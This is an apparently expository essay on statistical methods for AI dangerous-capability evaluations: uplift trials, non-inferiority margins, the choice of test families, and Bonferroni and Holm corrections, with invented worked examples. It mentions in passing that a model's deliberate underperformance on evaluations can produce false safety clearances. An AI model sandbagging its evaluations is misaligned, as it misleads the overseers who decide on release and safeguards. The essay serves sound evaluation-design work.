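More data helps even more with rare failures. Suppose a developer tests twelve categories of harm with 299 prompts each and allows no harmful answers. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would pass all twelve only 3% of the time. If the developer instead used 773 prompts per category and allowed up to three harmful answers in each, the same model would pass all twelve 91% of the time. The chance of a false clearance would still be at most 5%, so the second plan gives the same protection even though it tolerates some harmful answers.

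### A non-inferiority test with numbers

Benchmarks come with a threshold, but an uplift trial compares two groups of people. It can show that any increase is smaller than a stated amount, called the margin, but it can't show that the difference is exactly zero. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) includes tests of whether a drug raises the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount, which is close to the question an uplift trial has to answer.

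Suppose a developer gives novices a laboratory task related to weapons and decides beforehand that an increase of 10 percentage points in the completion rate would be unacceptable. The null hypothesis is that the model raises the rate by at least 10 points. Following the agency's convention, the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference and clears the model only if the whole interval lies below 10, which limits false clearances to 2.5%. It would raise a warning if the whole interval lay above zero. In both trials below, 20% of the people without the model and 24% of those with it complete the task:

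| People per group | Difference | 95% interval | Warning? | Cleared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 points | −4.1 to 12.1 | No | No |
| 400 | 4 points | −1.7 to 9.7 | No | Yes |

Neither trial produces a warning, but only the larger one shows that the increase is below the developer's limit of 10 points. Even in that trial, the best estimate is that the model helps a little. Clearance means that any help is smaller than the limit, and neither trial would have cleared the model if the limit had been 5 points.

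The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. According to the European Medicines Agency, a company should base a safety margin on an acceptable increase in risk and fix it before the trial. The agency strongly discourages changing it afterwards. It also objects to choosing an arbitrary margin just so that a trial of feasible size can meet it. If no feasible trial could exclude a difference that matters, the company should say so.

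For a drug's benefits, earlier trials can help set the margin. In the agency's worked example, an existing drug beats a placebo by 10 to 16 points, so a company that wants to preserve at least 60% of the lower figure gets a margin of 4 points. No such calculation exists for weapons. A developer has to say how much additional risk it would accept, preferably in concrete terms. A margin of 10 points, for example, means accepting up to two additional successes for every twenty people who try. That might be acceptable for an early and easily blocked step, but hardly for the last one.

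The virology trial with 153 novices shows how much this choice matters, because its 95% interval reached up to 2.6 times the control group's completion rate. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend following a non-significant uplift result with an equivalence test, using bounds set beforehand for policy reasons. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that might cause concern. By that standard, the trial would clear the mid-2025 models. But five times the control group's rate of 6.6% is 33%, and it is hard to see why a model that enabled one novice in four to finish the core tasks should pass. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, an article on drug research, gives a much stricter example, in which an increase in risk by a factor of up to 1.25 counts as modest. The trial falls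 far short of ruling out an increase of that size. Because the interval is already public, anyone choosing between these margins now would know which result each one gives.

Strict margins are expensive. If the model has no effect and 20% of people complete the task with or without it, a developer needs about 340 people per group for a 90% chance of clearance with a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 1,350 with a margin of 5. At the virology trial's cost per participant, the trial with the 10-point margin would cost more than $8 million and the one with the 5-point margin more than $33 million. Most developers will not run either trial, and those who don't should not claim that a trial has cleared their model.

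An equivalence test checks whether a difference is small in both directions, while a non-inferiority test checks only one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which runs two one-sided tests, one against an upper bound and one against a lower bound. Both have to reject, so the "all" rule applies and each can use the full alpha. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, based their account of generic-drug testing on this connection between equivalence testing and the "all" rule. For dangerous capabilities, the upper bound is usually enough, since a model that makes novices worse at building weapons is not a concern.

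### Tests that could not have found anything

Running a test poorly can make a false clearance more likely without making a false warning more likely. Medical statisticians call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". The European Medicines Agency explains that a lack of it raises the risk of a false claim of non-inferiority, but not of superiority, because sloppy trials make treatments look alike. In tests of an AI model, bad prompts, missing tools, refusals or, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, deliberate underperformance by the model can lower the scores and lead to a false clearance. The 5% limit doesn't protect against this because it covers only chance errors.

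Drug trials can check for this with a third group. Some patients get the new drug, some a placebo and some an established drug that is known to work. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial was not sensitive enough to support a conclusion about the new one. EMEA requires no correction for the three comparisons in such a trial when all three must succeed.

An uplift trial could copy this design by adding a group helped by a human expert. If expert help had raised the completion rate in the virology trial to 40%, the low figure for the AI group would be fairly reassuring. If expert help had made no difference either, the task would probably have been too hard, or eight weeks too short, to show whether any kind of help works.

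## Decide which comparisons form the family

Before correcting for multiple tests, an analyst has to decide which tests to count together as a family. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Shaffer, 1995) describes this as perhaps the most crucial decision in the analysis.

She gives an example from a national assessment of American schools. The report compared 40 jurisdictions (states, territories and the District of Columbia) in pairs, which makes 780 comparisons, and tested each at a level of 0.05/780, or about 0.00006. An official who cares only about how one state compares with the other 39 could reasonably test each of those differences at 0.05/39, or about 0.0013. Some differences would then be significant for the official but not in the report, even though the scores are the same. Neither threshold is a mistake, because the official is picking results from 39 comparisons and the report from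 all 780.

### What statisticians mean by a family

The American statistician John Tukey introduced the term in the early 1950s. His main work on the subject, a book-length manuscript from 1953, was not printed in full for four decades. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons* (Benjamini and Braun, 2002) finds in it the idea of an error rate as a budget, which an analyst should spend wisely by choosing the right family or by giving some groups of comparisons priority over others. Tukey's own families were mostly mathematical, such as all the pairwise differences between a set of averages, so they don't help a developer decide whether a virology test belongs in the same family as a hacking test.

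In 1959, the psychologist Thomas Ryan counted errors per experiment and did not use the term "family". Shaffer observes that counting this way suited small, limited experiments. She thinks it is unreasonable, if not impossible, to control errors over every potential comparison in a survey with thousands of variables.

Hochberg and Tamhane's 1987 textbook defines a family as any collection of inferences for which a combined measure of error is meaningful. That is correct, but the analyst still has to decide when a combined measure is meaningful. The statistician David Cox thought it often isn't. Gregorich (2018) quotes his 1965 remark that being able to calculate the probability that many statements are all correct doesn't usually make that probability relevant to the uncertainty of one of them.

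Yoav Benjamini offers a more practical definition of a family as the smallest set of inferences that are interchangeable in meaning for the purpose of the research, and from which someone could select results for action, presentation or highlighting. Each part of this definition affects how many comparisons the family includes.

The family includes every result that a developer could have selected, including those it didn't pick. If a developer would have written about whichever of five scores was highest, all five belong in the family, even though only one appears in the summary.

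"Action, presentation or highlighting" includes selection that readers can see. Benjamini (2020) argues in *Selective Inference* that visible selection does as much damage as hidden selection. He cites a study that tested for associations between influenza vaccination in pregnancy and autism. It assessed eight associations, or sixteen by another count, and its abstract named the one that looked significant, vaccination in the first trimester. The researchers also reported a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value well above 5%, but many readers, including physicians and journalists, mainly read abstracts.

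"Interchangeable" is the hardest condition to apply. It means that either of two results would support the same claim. If a model does well on either virology questions or a long virology task, the developer would write that it may help people make known biological weapons. Doing well on a hacking test would support a different claim. The virology and hacking results become interchangeable only if the claim is broader, for example that the model is too dangerous to release.

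The word "smallest" keeps the family from growing without limit. Critics of corrections have long objected that if an analyst must count every test in a study, nothing stops the count from including every test in the analyst's career. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that readers usually care about one investigation, not a career. He calls the choice of family "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of sample size or alpha.

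### From subtasks to the whole report

Applying Benjamini's definition to a suite of dangerous-capability evaluations means asking, at each level, who could select, what they could highlight, and what decision follows.

| Level | Who could select | What they could highlight | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks and metrics | The team running the evaluation | The most striking subtask or measure | Whether this evaluation gives a warning |
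| Prompts and tools | The same team | The setting with the highest or lowest score | Which score enters the report |
| Repeated attempts | The same team | The best attempt or the average | Which score enters the report |
| Snapshots | Training and evaluation staff | The strongest version or the final one | Which version to hold against the threshold |
| Evaluations of one danger | Authors of that chapter | One alarming or reassuring test | Safeguards against that danger |
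| Whole report | Authors of the summary, journalists, officials | One danger among several | Whether to release the model |

A run-level family consists of the comparisons from one evaluation of one model, across its subtasks, metrics and settings. Its size depends on what the developer committed to beforehand. ExploitBench, the browser-attack test in the Mythos 5.1 card, produces three summary measures. If the developer names one in advance as the measure that counts, the family has one member and the other two measures are descriptive. Frane doubts that any competent statistician would adjust a study's main test for descriptive follow-ups like these. If a high value on any of the three would raise a warning, the family has three members and Bonferroni gives each a significance level of 0.0167.

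Prompts and tools are harder to handle because developers search for the best setting on purpose. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with a better prompt and a code interpreter, and an attacker would look for that combination too. Suppose a team tries ten settings on the 100-question benchmark and reports the highest score. If the true score is 50% in every setting and the chance errors are independent, at least one setting gives a false alarm 40% of the time, and the best score averages about 58%. As with snapshots, the real inflation is smaller because the settings use the same questions. But the ten scores are still a family, since each measures whether the model can do the task at all and the team picks one of them.

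The team can avoid this correction by choosing the setting on one set of questions and testing the model on another. Benjamini describes this method, called sample-splitting, as one of the standard ways to handle selection. The final test is then a single comparison, no matter how many settings the team tried first.

Repeated attempts usually add data to a comparison rather than create new ones. A developer that averages eight attempts still has one comparison, with less noise. A developer that counts a success in any of eight attempts is measuring a different quantity. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 57% of the time, and that figure may be the relevant one if an attacker can keep trying. In that case, the developer should set a threshold for success within eight attempts, and it then doesn't need to divide alpha by eight. Attempts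 enter the family only if the developer can choose, after seeing the results, whether to report the average or the best.

Comparisons from different snapshots belong in one family when they are used to answer the same question. A developer that reports the highest score from any snapshot, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, treats the snapshots as interchangeable estimates of an upper limit. Four snapshots in three settings then give twelve comparisons from a single benchmark. But a helpful-only snapshot can also indicate what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the model's refusals, while the final snapshot indicates what an ordinary user could do. If the developer draws separate conclusions from the two snapshots and takes separate precautions, their comparisons form separate families.

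A threat-model family contains all the comparisons that bear on one danger. It is better to group them by the decision they inform than by their subject. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with seven thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Four of the tests concern known weapons and three concern novel ones, and Anthropic attaches different safeguards to the two classifications, so the tests are better treated as two families. If each comparison were a statistical test, the significance level would be 0.0125 for each of the four and 0.0167 for each of the three, whereas a single family would require 0.0071 for all seven.

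A report-level family contains every comparison behind one system card or risk report, across all dangers. The main dispute is whether to ever correct over a family this large, and the answer depends partly on which results the developer wants.

### Selecting the reassuring results

The literature on multiple comparisons mostly assumes that researchers want significant results. Frane attributes their reluctance to apply corrections partly to the pressure to publish discoveries. A developer about to release a model usually wants a non-significant result, and can often get one by quoting a test that gave no warning.

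A test that gives no warning is easy to find, even when the model is above the threshold. Suppose a danger has three independent tests like the 100-question benchmark, and the model's true score is 55% on each, five points above the threshold. Each test has only a 24% chance of giving a warning, so the chance that at least one gives none is almost 99%. Even with a true score of 65%, at least one of three tests would give no warning about a quarter of the time, and at least one of twelve about two-thirds of the time. Correcting the warning tests makes this worse because it raises the score needed for a warning, which leaves more tests that give no warning and can be quoted.

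For a claim that a model is safe, the family consists of all the tests the developer could have chosen to support the claim. If passing any one of three tests would be enough, the developer should divide alpha by three. If the model must pass all three, the developer can run each test at the full alpha, as Berger proved.

Omitting results also matters more when a report calls a model safe. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) is relaxed about researchers leaving out inconclusive tests, but considers it more serious to leave out a significant result that contradicts the author's claim. A warning is such a result when the report claims the model is safe.

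The developer can also choose the family to influence the outcome. A developer that wants to avoid warnings has reason to argue for a large family, because correcting for more comparisons makes each warning harder to trigger. In most of science the usual concern is that researchers who want discoveries will argue for small families, so journals and referees ask for more correction. An outside reviewer of a release suite has to reverse that habit and check whether the family is too large.

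### One family for the whole report?

The best argument for treating the whole report as one family applies when any single warning can stop a release, since the decision is then the same whichever danger triggers the warning. A developer that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% within each of four dangers would still have a 19% chance of stopping the release by mistake, if the tests are independent and the model is exactly at every threshold. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer has to correct across the whole report.

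The reasoning is valid, but its premise seldom holds. A warning about one danger normally leads to more tests or stronger safeguards against that danger. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after it had crossed six of seven lines, and OpenAI planned restricted access for advanced cybersecurity work when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level. Where a policy does let one warning stop a release, the report-level family is the right one for calculating how often a release will be stopped by mistake. The developer may still accept a rate above 5%, because a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a missed danger.

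Counting every test in the report also makes sense for claims about the report as a whole. In his 1953 manuscript, Tukey noted that 250 independent tests at the 5% level will produce 12.5 significant results on average when there is no effect anywhere, so finding 18 is weak evidence of a real effect. The same caution applies to a critic's claim that a model set off 18 alarms in 250 tests.

The other argument for a large family is that every comparison an analyst performs should count. For this reason, *evalci* corrects its ranking of models for all 36 pairs, not just the eight highlighted gaps. After the correction, three of those eight gaps are not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

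For a ranking, 36 comparisons is a sensible count, since a reader can pick out any pair. In this example, the choice of family made no difference because the library uses the Holm correction, which relaxes the significance threshold after each rejection. Of the 36 differences, 33 are so large that Holm rejects their null hypotheses first, leaving three doubtful comparisons. The smallest unadjusted p-value among those three must be about 0.022, which Holm multiplies by three, the number of comparisons left, to get 0.065. A family of only the eight highlighted gaps would have left the same three comparisons and given the same figure. Under Holm, a large family makes little difference when most results are overwhelming.

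"Every comparison performed" is too broad a general rule because it includes comparisons that nobody would have highlighted in place of the result in question. A developer testing for hacking ability, for example, need not count a comparison of how politely the model refuses requests. The rule is also too narrow because it leaves out comparisons that the analyst would have made if the earlier ones had turned out differently. Frane notes that without a plan the number of potential tests may be indeterminate, and that correcting for the tests actually run then gives a false sense of security. But *evalci* is right that leaving a comparison out of the report doesn't remove it from the family.

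One argument against treating the whole report as one family is that different dangers call for different decisions, often by different people. Like the official in the school example, an official responsible for biosecurity has no reason to discount a biological result because the developer also tested for hacking and manipulation. Statisticians have long disagreed about how far to pool. Shaffer reports that analysts of experiments with several factors typically treat the main effects of each factor as a separate family, although Tukey gave an example in which all seven tests in a small experiment formed one family. Bradley Efron later argued for separating very different groups, because pooling them can hide real effects where they are common and let through too many false ones where they are rare. He was discussing methods that control the proportion of false discoveries. Of these two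 errors, a Bonferroni correction over the pooled set can cause only the hiding of real effects, which is the worse error in a safety test.

Some opponents of correction argue that publishing every result makes it unnecessary, because readers can then judge for themselves. Goeman (2022), reviewing an earlier paper by Rubin, partly agrees, but says one can argue for unadjusted tests only if all the results are presented side by side with equal emphasis. A system card with a summary doesn't meet that condition, because its authors choose what goes into the summary.

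Benjamini has evidence that publishing everything isn't enough. He and his colleagues reexamined the 100 psychology papers that a large project had tried to replicate. The papers contained 72 inferences each on average, and only 10 of the 98 that had set out to show an effect had corrected for selection, even partly. When the team applied a fairly lenient correction, 22 results were no longer significant, and 21 of those had failed to replicate. The correction picked out unreliable findings much better than chance, since about two-thirds of all the main results failed to replicate and a random set of 22 would have included 14 or 15 failures.

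That result supports correcting within a study whose authors select from many related findings, but it doesn't support pooling comparisons across dangers. The correction lost one sound finding for every 21 unsound ones it removed, in a field where the original authors wanted positive results. The ratio could be much worse in a suite where the developer hopes for negative results.

### Do claims about single tests need a correction?

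Some critics reject family-wise correction altogether. The best known, epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, makes two objections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argues that a correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis", which treats chance as the first explanation for everything the researcher observes. Rothman thinks this undermines empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. He also argues that reducing false alarms about null associations means missing more real associations.

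The first objection fails because the Bonferroni guarantee doesn't depend on the universal null hypothesis being true. The guarantee therefore holds for frontier models, even though nobody seriously believes that a 2026 model falls below every threshold in a suite. Goeman illustrates this with a well-known cartoon in which scientists test whether any of 20 colours of jelly bean cause acne. If none do, uncorrected tests at the 5% level produce at least one false claim 64% of the time. If two colours do cause acne, the figure is still 60%, because any of the other 18 can produce a false claim. The universal null hypothesis is the worst case, but a developer whose model is dangerous in two respects can still raise a false alarm about another.

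Rothman's second objection is sound. Frane answers that researchers should guard against missed effects by collecting more data, not by tolerating more false positives. That is good advice when a developer can add questions to a benchmark, but it is less helpful for a laboratory trial that costs $1.9 million. A developer that can't afford a larger trial has to choose between a higher risk of missed effects and a higher risk of false positives.

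In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) makes a more careful argument that the need for a correction depends on what the analyst claims. Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false rejection in the group, but not the chance of a false rejection in any particular test. An analyst who makes a separate claim about each hypothesis, based on one test at the 5% level, has a 5% error rate for each claim, even with millions of claims in the same study. Only a joint claim that at least one of several hypotheses holds needs a correction, because a false rejection in any one of the tests could wrongly establish it.

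On this view, many corrections are inconsistent with the conclusions they accompany. Rubin discusses an experiment on study methods that tested two outcomes at a corrected level of 0.025. The p-values were 0.003 for what students expected to learn and 0.048 for what they learned. The researchers drew a separate conclusion about each outcome and reported no significant difference in learning. Rubin objects that they should have used 0.05 for separate conclusions, which would have made the difference in learning significant. The practice seems to be common. García-Pérez reviewed 109 psychology articles that used such corrections and found that in every one the researchers interpreted their tests individually.

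In the 2026 paper, Rubin extends the argument to results that a researcher picked from a larger set without saying so. If officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce only the positive result, their selection doesn't make the test less accurate for that athlete. Rubin contrasts this "formal inference" approach with the "error statistical" approach of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that the search for a significant result is part of the test, so the error rate has to cover the whole search.

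Both calculations are correct, but they measure different risks. Suppose all 20 athletes are clean, the tests are independent and each wrongly flags a clean athlete 5% of the time. Any particular athlete has a 5% risk of a false accusation, as Rubin says. But the officials will accuse at least one innocent athlete 64% of the time, and the public learns only about the accused. A reader of a system card is in the same position when the summary features the most alarming result. The error rate for one test chosen in advance doesn't measure how often featured results are wrong.

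Goeman also raises a logical objection. Under Rubin's rule, an analyst may claim without correction that teal jelly beans cause acne, but needs a correction to claim that at least one colour does, even though the second claim follows from the first and is less specific. In a release suite, a developer could report without correction that a model crossed the line on a particular virology test, but not that it crossed the line on at least one. Rubin can reply that these are separate decisions with separate error rates. But developers act on what their results imply, so a rule that forbids an obvious implication is hard to use.

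Rubin's basic advice, to fit the correction to the claim, still holds despite these objections, and it leads to nearly the same families as Benjamini's definition. Rubin says that a joint test treats its hypotheses as theoretically interchangeable, which is close to Benjamini's condition. "The model may give meaningful help with known weapons" is a joint claim if any of several tests can establish it, so Rubin too would correct within that threat-model family. Neither approach calls for a correction across dangers when the developer makes a separate claim and a separate decision about each. But if someone singles out one danger because of its results, Benjamini would adjust alpha and Rubin would not.

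### Highlighting one danger out of four

Suppose a developer tests for four dangers with three tests each, and its summary features the danger with the lowest p-value. The developer applies a Bonferroni correction within each danger, so each test has a significance level of 0.0167. If the model is right at the threshold on all twelve tests and the tests are independent, any danger chosen in advance has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the featured danger has an 18% chance, because the summary always features the danger with the most extreme result.

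Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, show how badly correcting only within selected families can fail. One of their examples has 100 families of two hypotheses each, with no real effects. The analyst selects every family with at least one p-value below 0.05, then applies a Bonferroni correction within each. On average, about half the selected families contain a false rejection, although the rate over all 100 families is only 5%.

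Their remedy is to lower the level in proportion to the selection. If the developer selects R of m families, it should test within each selected family at:

R × α/m

Here m counts families, not tests. With one danger out of four, the level for the featured danger is 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The Bonferroni correction within that danger divides this by three, which gives 0.0042 per test, and the chance that the featured danger contains a false alarm falls from 18% to just under 5%. On the 100-question benchmark, the levels work out as follows:

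| Dangers featured (R) | Level for each danger | Level for each test | Warning at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0042 | 64 or more |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 63 or more |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 62 or more |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.0167 | 62 or more |

A developer that features a single danger gets the same threshold as one that corrects for all twelve tests. This makes the argument from full publication more precise: a developer that gives all four dangers equal space hasn't selected any, so it doesn't need to correct across dangers, but it still needs to correct for the tests within each.

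The method controls an average. Take the share of featured dangers that contain at least one false alarm, and count it as zero if the developer features none. Over many repetitions, this share averages at most α. To see why, suppose that the developer features k dangers, including danger i. A false alarm in danger i then adds 1/k to the share. The developer tests danger i at level kα/m, so the expected contribution of danger i is at most:

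(1/k) × (kα/m) = α/m

The k cancels, and adding up the contributions of all m dangers gives at most α.

The cancellation works only under two conditions. One is that the selection rule is what Benjamini and Bogomolov call simple. A rule is simple if changing danger i's p-values, while danger i stays selected and the other dangers' p-values stay the same, never changes the number of dangers selected. Featuring the most alarming danger is a simple rule, and so is featuring every danger with a p-value below 0.05. Featuring the most alarming danger, and also the runner-up if the top p-value is below 0.001, is not a simple rule. With such a rule, the developer has to replace R, for each featured danger, with the smallest number of dangers it could have featured if that danger had stayed selected but its p-values had varied. If the top p-value is 0.0005 and the runner-up's is 0.01, that number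 is one for the top danger and two for the runner-up, so their levels are 0.0125 and 0.025.

The basic proof also requires the p-values to be independent across families. This is plausible if each danger has separate questions, but picking one snapshot because it scored well on everything would violate it. Benjamini and Bogomolov prove another version for p-values that tend, in a precise sense, to rise and fall together. It requires the developer to use a Bonferroni correction within each danger, and lower p-values elsewhere must never reduce the number of dangers selected. Featuring a fixed number of the most alarming dangers satisfies the second condition. Nobody can check either condition if staff choose what to feature by discussion.

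No method can guarantee a 5% error rate for each danger given that the developer featured it. If the developer features only dangers in which some test rejected, any featured danger in which the model is below every threshold must contain a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the four dangers at or below 5%, the developer has to test each danger at α/4, however many it features, which amounts to a report-level correction.

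The same formula applies to reassuring results. Suppose the developer runs clearance tests for all four dangers, requires a model to pass all three tests for a danger, and then features the danger with the most reassuring scores. The level for that danger is 0.0125. The developer doesn't divide this by three, because the model has to pass every test. On the 100-question benchmark, the model must score 38 or less on each test, instead of 41 or less.

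## Apply Bonferroni and Holm to a suite of twelve evaluations

After choosing the family, the analyst has to choose a correction. Bonferroni tests every comparison in a family of m at the same level, α/m. The stepwise version comes from Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, and relaxes that level after each rejection:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
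2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is above that level, stop. No test in the family gives a warning.
3. Otherwise, count that test as a warning and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1).
4. Carry on with α/(m − 2), α/(m − 3) and so on, up to α for the last test. Stop at the first p-value above its level. That test and all the later ones give no warning.

Holm's stopping rule can look harsh. With two tests and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the procedure stops at the first test because 0.03 is above 0.025, so the second gives no warning even though 0.04 is below 0.05. Hochberg's variant starts from the largest p-value and would count both as warnings. But it needs assumptions about how the p-values are related, so *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, an introduction for medical researchers, covers Holm's method and leaves out Hochberg's.

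### Why Holm is as safe as Bonferroni

Holm's proof uses the same union bound as Bonferroni's. Suppose k of the m null hypotheses are true. The chance that at least one of these k has a p-value at or below α/k is at most k × α/k = α. So with probability at least 1 − α, all k have p-values above α/k.

In that case the procedure can't reject any true null hypothesis. When it reaches the first one, it has rejected only false hypotheses. There are m − k of those, so at least k hypotheses remain and the current level is at most α/k. The p-value is above that level, so the procedure stops.

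Holm also never gives fewer warnings than Bonferroni. Each of its levels is at least α/m, so if a p-value is low enough for Bonferroni, it and all the smaller ones tested before it are low enough for Holm.

How much Holm's method gains over Bonferroni depends on the other results in the family. Holm gives an example with ten independent tests, in which four null hypotheses are true, four are overwhelmingly false, and two are moderately false, with true effects of three standard errors. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, while Holm's method detects both 56.5% of the time. Holm's method usually rejects the four overwhelmingly false hypotheses first, then starts testing the remaining six at a level of 0.0083 instead of 0.005. If all the null hypotheses are nearly true, there are no early rejections to raise the level, so the gain is small.

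### Twelve p-values and three dangers

Suppose a developer runs twelve evaluations: five for biology, four for cyber and three for autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. In each, the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, and α is 0.05. The p-values are invented:

| Danger | p-values |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.003, 0.011, 0.020, 0.240, 0.600 |
| Cyber | 0.0044, 0.012, 0.030, 0.410 |
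| Autonomy | 0.045, 0.200, 0.700 |

Without a correction, seven tests give a warning. If each danger is its own family, Bonferroni tests biology at 0.05/5, cyber at 0.05/4 and autonomy at 0.05/3. In the biology family, Holm finds one more warning than Bonferroni:

| Biology p-value | Bonferroni level | Holm level | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | Both |
| 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | Holm only |
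| 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | Neither (Holm stops here) |
| 0.240 | 0.0100 | Not reached | Neither |
| 0.600 | 0.0100 | Not reached | Neither |

In the cyber family, the p-values 0.0044 and 0.012 are warnings under both methods. Holm stops at 0.030 because its third level is 0.025. Autonomy has no warning under either method, since 0.045 is above 0.0167.

If all twelve evaluations in the report are treated as one family, Bonferroni tests each at 0.05/12, or 0.00417. The smallest biology p-value, 0.003, is below that threshold, but the smallest cyber p-value, 0.0044, is just above it. Holm applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so the biology result is still significant. The next threshold is 0.05/11, or 0.00455, which makes the cyber result significant too. The third p-value, 0.011, is above its threshold of 0.05/10, or 0.005, so Holm stops there and none of the remaining results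 are significant.

| Correction | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Warnings | Dangers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Bonferroni, one family per danger | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Holm, one family per danger | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Bonferroni, one family for the report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Holm, one family for the report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

So the same twelve results can yield between one and seven warnings. The last column varies less, and it matters most to a developer that adds safeguards separately for each danger.

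Software usually reports the same decisions as adjusted p-values, which the analyst compares with 0.05. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by m. Holm multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. In the report-level family, the first two become 0.036 and 0.048. The third, 0.011, becomes 0.11. The fourth would be 0.012 × 9, or 0.108, so Holm raises it to 0.11. Three gaps in the *evalci* ranking share the adjusted value 0.065 for the same reason. *evalci* therefore advises using these numbers to apply the corrected threshold, not as precise measures of the evidence for each comparison.

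### When the choice between them matters

Bonferroni and Holm both start by comparing the smallest p-value in a family of m tests with α/m. Both methods give at least one warning if that p-value is at or below α/m, and neither gives any otherwise. Holm therefore helps only when it matters which tests gave a warning, or how many.

With one family per danger, the choice between Bonferroni and Holm often doesn't matter. Both methods flag biology and cyber. Holm adds a second biology warning, but this changes nothing if the first already triggers the full set of safeguards. The choice would matter if the developer's safeguards depended on which test produced the warning. Suppose the p-value of 0.003 came from a question benchmark and the 0.011 from a test of evading the checks on DNA orders. Only the second result would be a reason to contact DNA suppliers, and the developer would miss it by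 using Bonferroni.

If we treat all twelve evaluations as one family, Bonferroni and Holm both produce a warning, but the developer also has to know which danger it concerns. Holm makes a practical difference here because it flags the cyber result, which misses the Bonferroni level by about 0.0002.

Near misses like this also happen with real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models in 15 pairs, so the Bonferroni level was 0.05/15, or 0.0033. One difference was significant in a paired test but not in a second, equally defensible analysis, where its p-value was 0.0034. Under Holm, it would have been significant in both, because its p-value was the third smallest and the third level is 0.05/13, or 0.0038.

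Holm's extra warnings, however, depend on the other results. In the invented suite, the cyber result counts at report level only because a biology result was even stronger. If the smallest biology p-value had been 0.005 instead of 0.003, Holm would have started with the cyber result and stopped there with no warnings, because 0.0044 is above 0.00417, even though the evidence about hacking would have been the same. Where different dangers lead to different safeguards, this is a further reason to keep them in separate families.

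Holm's method also doesn't improve confidence intervals, as Holm points out. A developer who reports intervals adjusted for twelve comparisons in a system card has to use the Bonferroni level for all of them. The interval for the cyber test would then reach slightly below the danger threshold, even though Holm's method counted the test as a warning. The developer should explain the mismatch, or readers will take it for a mistake.

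### Dilution by added tests

Suppose the developer adds eight tests that nobody expects to give a warning, perhaps because the model is far below their thresholds. The report-level family grows from 12 to 20, and the Bonferroni level falls from 0.0042 to 0.0025. The biology result, at 0.003, is no longer significant. Holm's first step uses the same level, so the procedure stops at the biology result and the cyber result is no longer significant either. The report now contains no warnings, although the model and its first twelve scores haven't changed.

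Adding only five tests removes the biology warning under either method. Under Holm, adding only one removes the cyber warning, because the significance level for the cyber test drops from 0.05/11 to 0.05/12. This can happen without bad faith, since a conscientious developer will add tests as new dangers come up.

Separate families limit the damage because extra tests for manipulation, for example, would not affect the results for biology or cyber. To remove every warning in biology, the developer would have to add twelve unpromising tests to that family, and to remove every warning in cyber, it would have to add eight.

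Dilution can also leave a small test unable to give a warning, however well the model performs. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* makes this point about medical studies with few patients and many measurements. For an agent task with eight independent runs and a 50% threshold, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0039, when the model succeeds every time. That is low enough for a warning in a family of 12 tests but not in a family of 20.

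In a large family of tests, a Bonferroni correction can make a small p-value nonsignificant. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) examined whether asking a chatbot for one quality, such as professionalism, reduces another, such as friendliness. For one model, that effect had a p-value of 0.0025, which rose to 0.392 after Bonferroni correction for a family of 156 tests. The study kept the correction smaller by treating each of its 16 combinations of model and subject area as a separate family, since a single family would have had 2,496 tests.

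Under Holm, adding tests that are certain to give a warning does not make it harder for the other tests to give one. Eight extra tests with p-values of 0.0001 would drop out in the first eight steps, and the original twelve would face the same thresholds as before, whereas Bonferroni would still correct for all 20. This is an advantage for current suites, which contain old benchmarks that every frontier model passes easily, such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

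### Choosing the family to get a result

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, argue that this dependence on other results makes Holm easy to abuse. They used published accuracies of time-series classification algorithms on 108 datasets. They added four algorithms to an original four, applied the Holm correction to all pairs and noted which differences among the original four were significant. Then they repeated this with different algorithms added to the same four.

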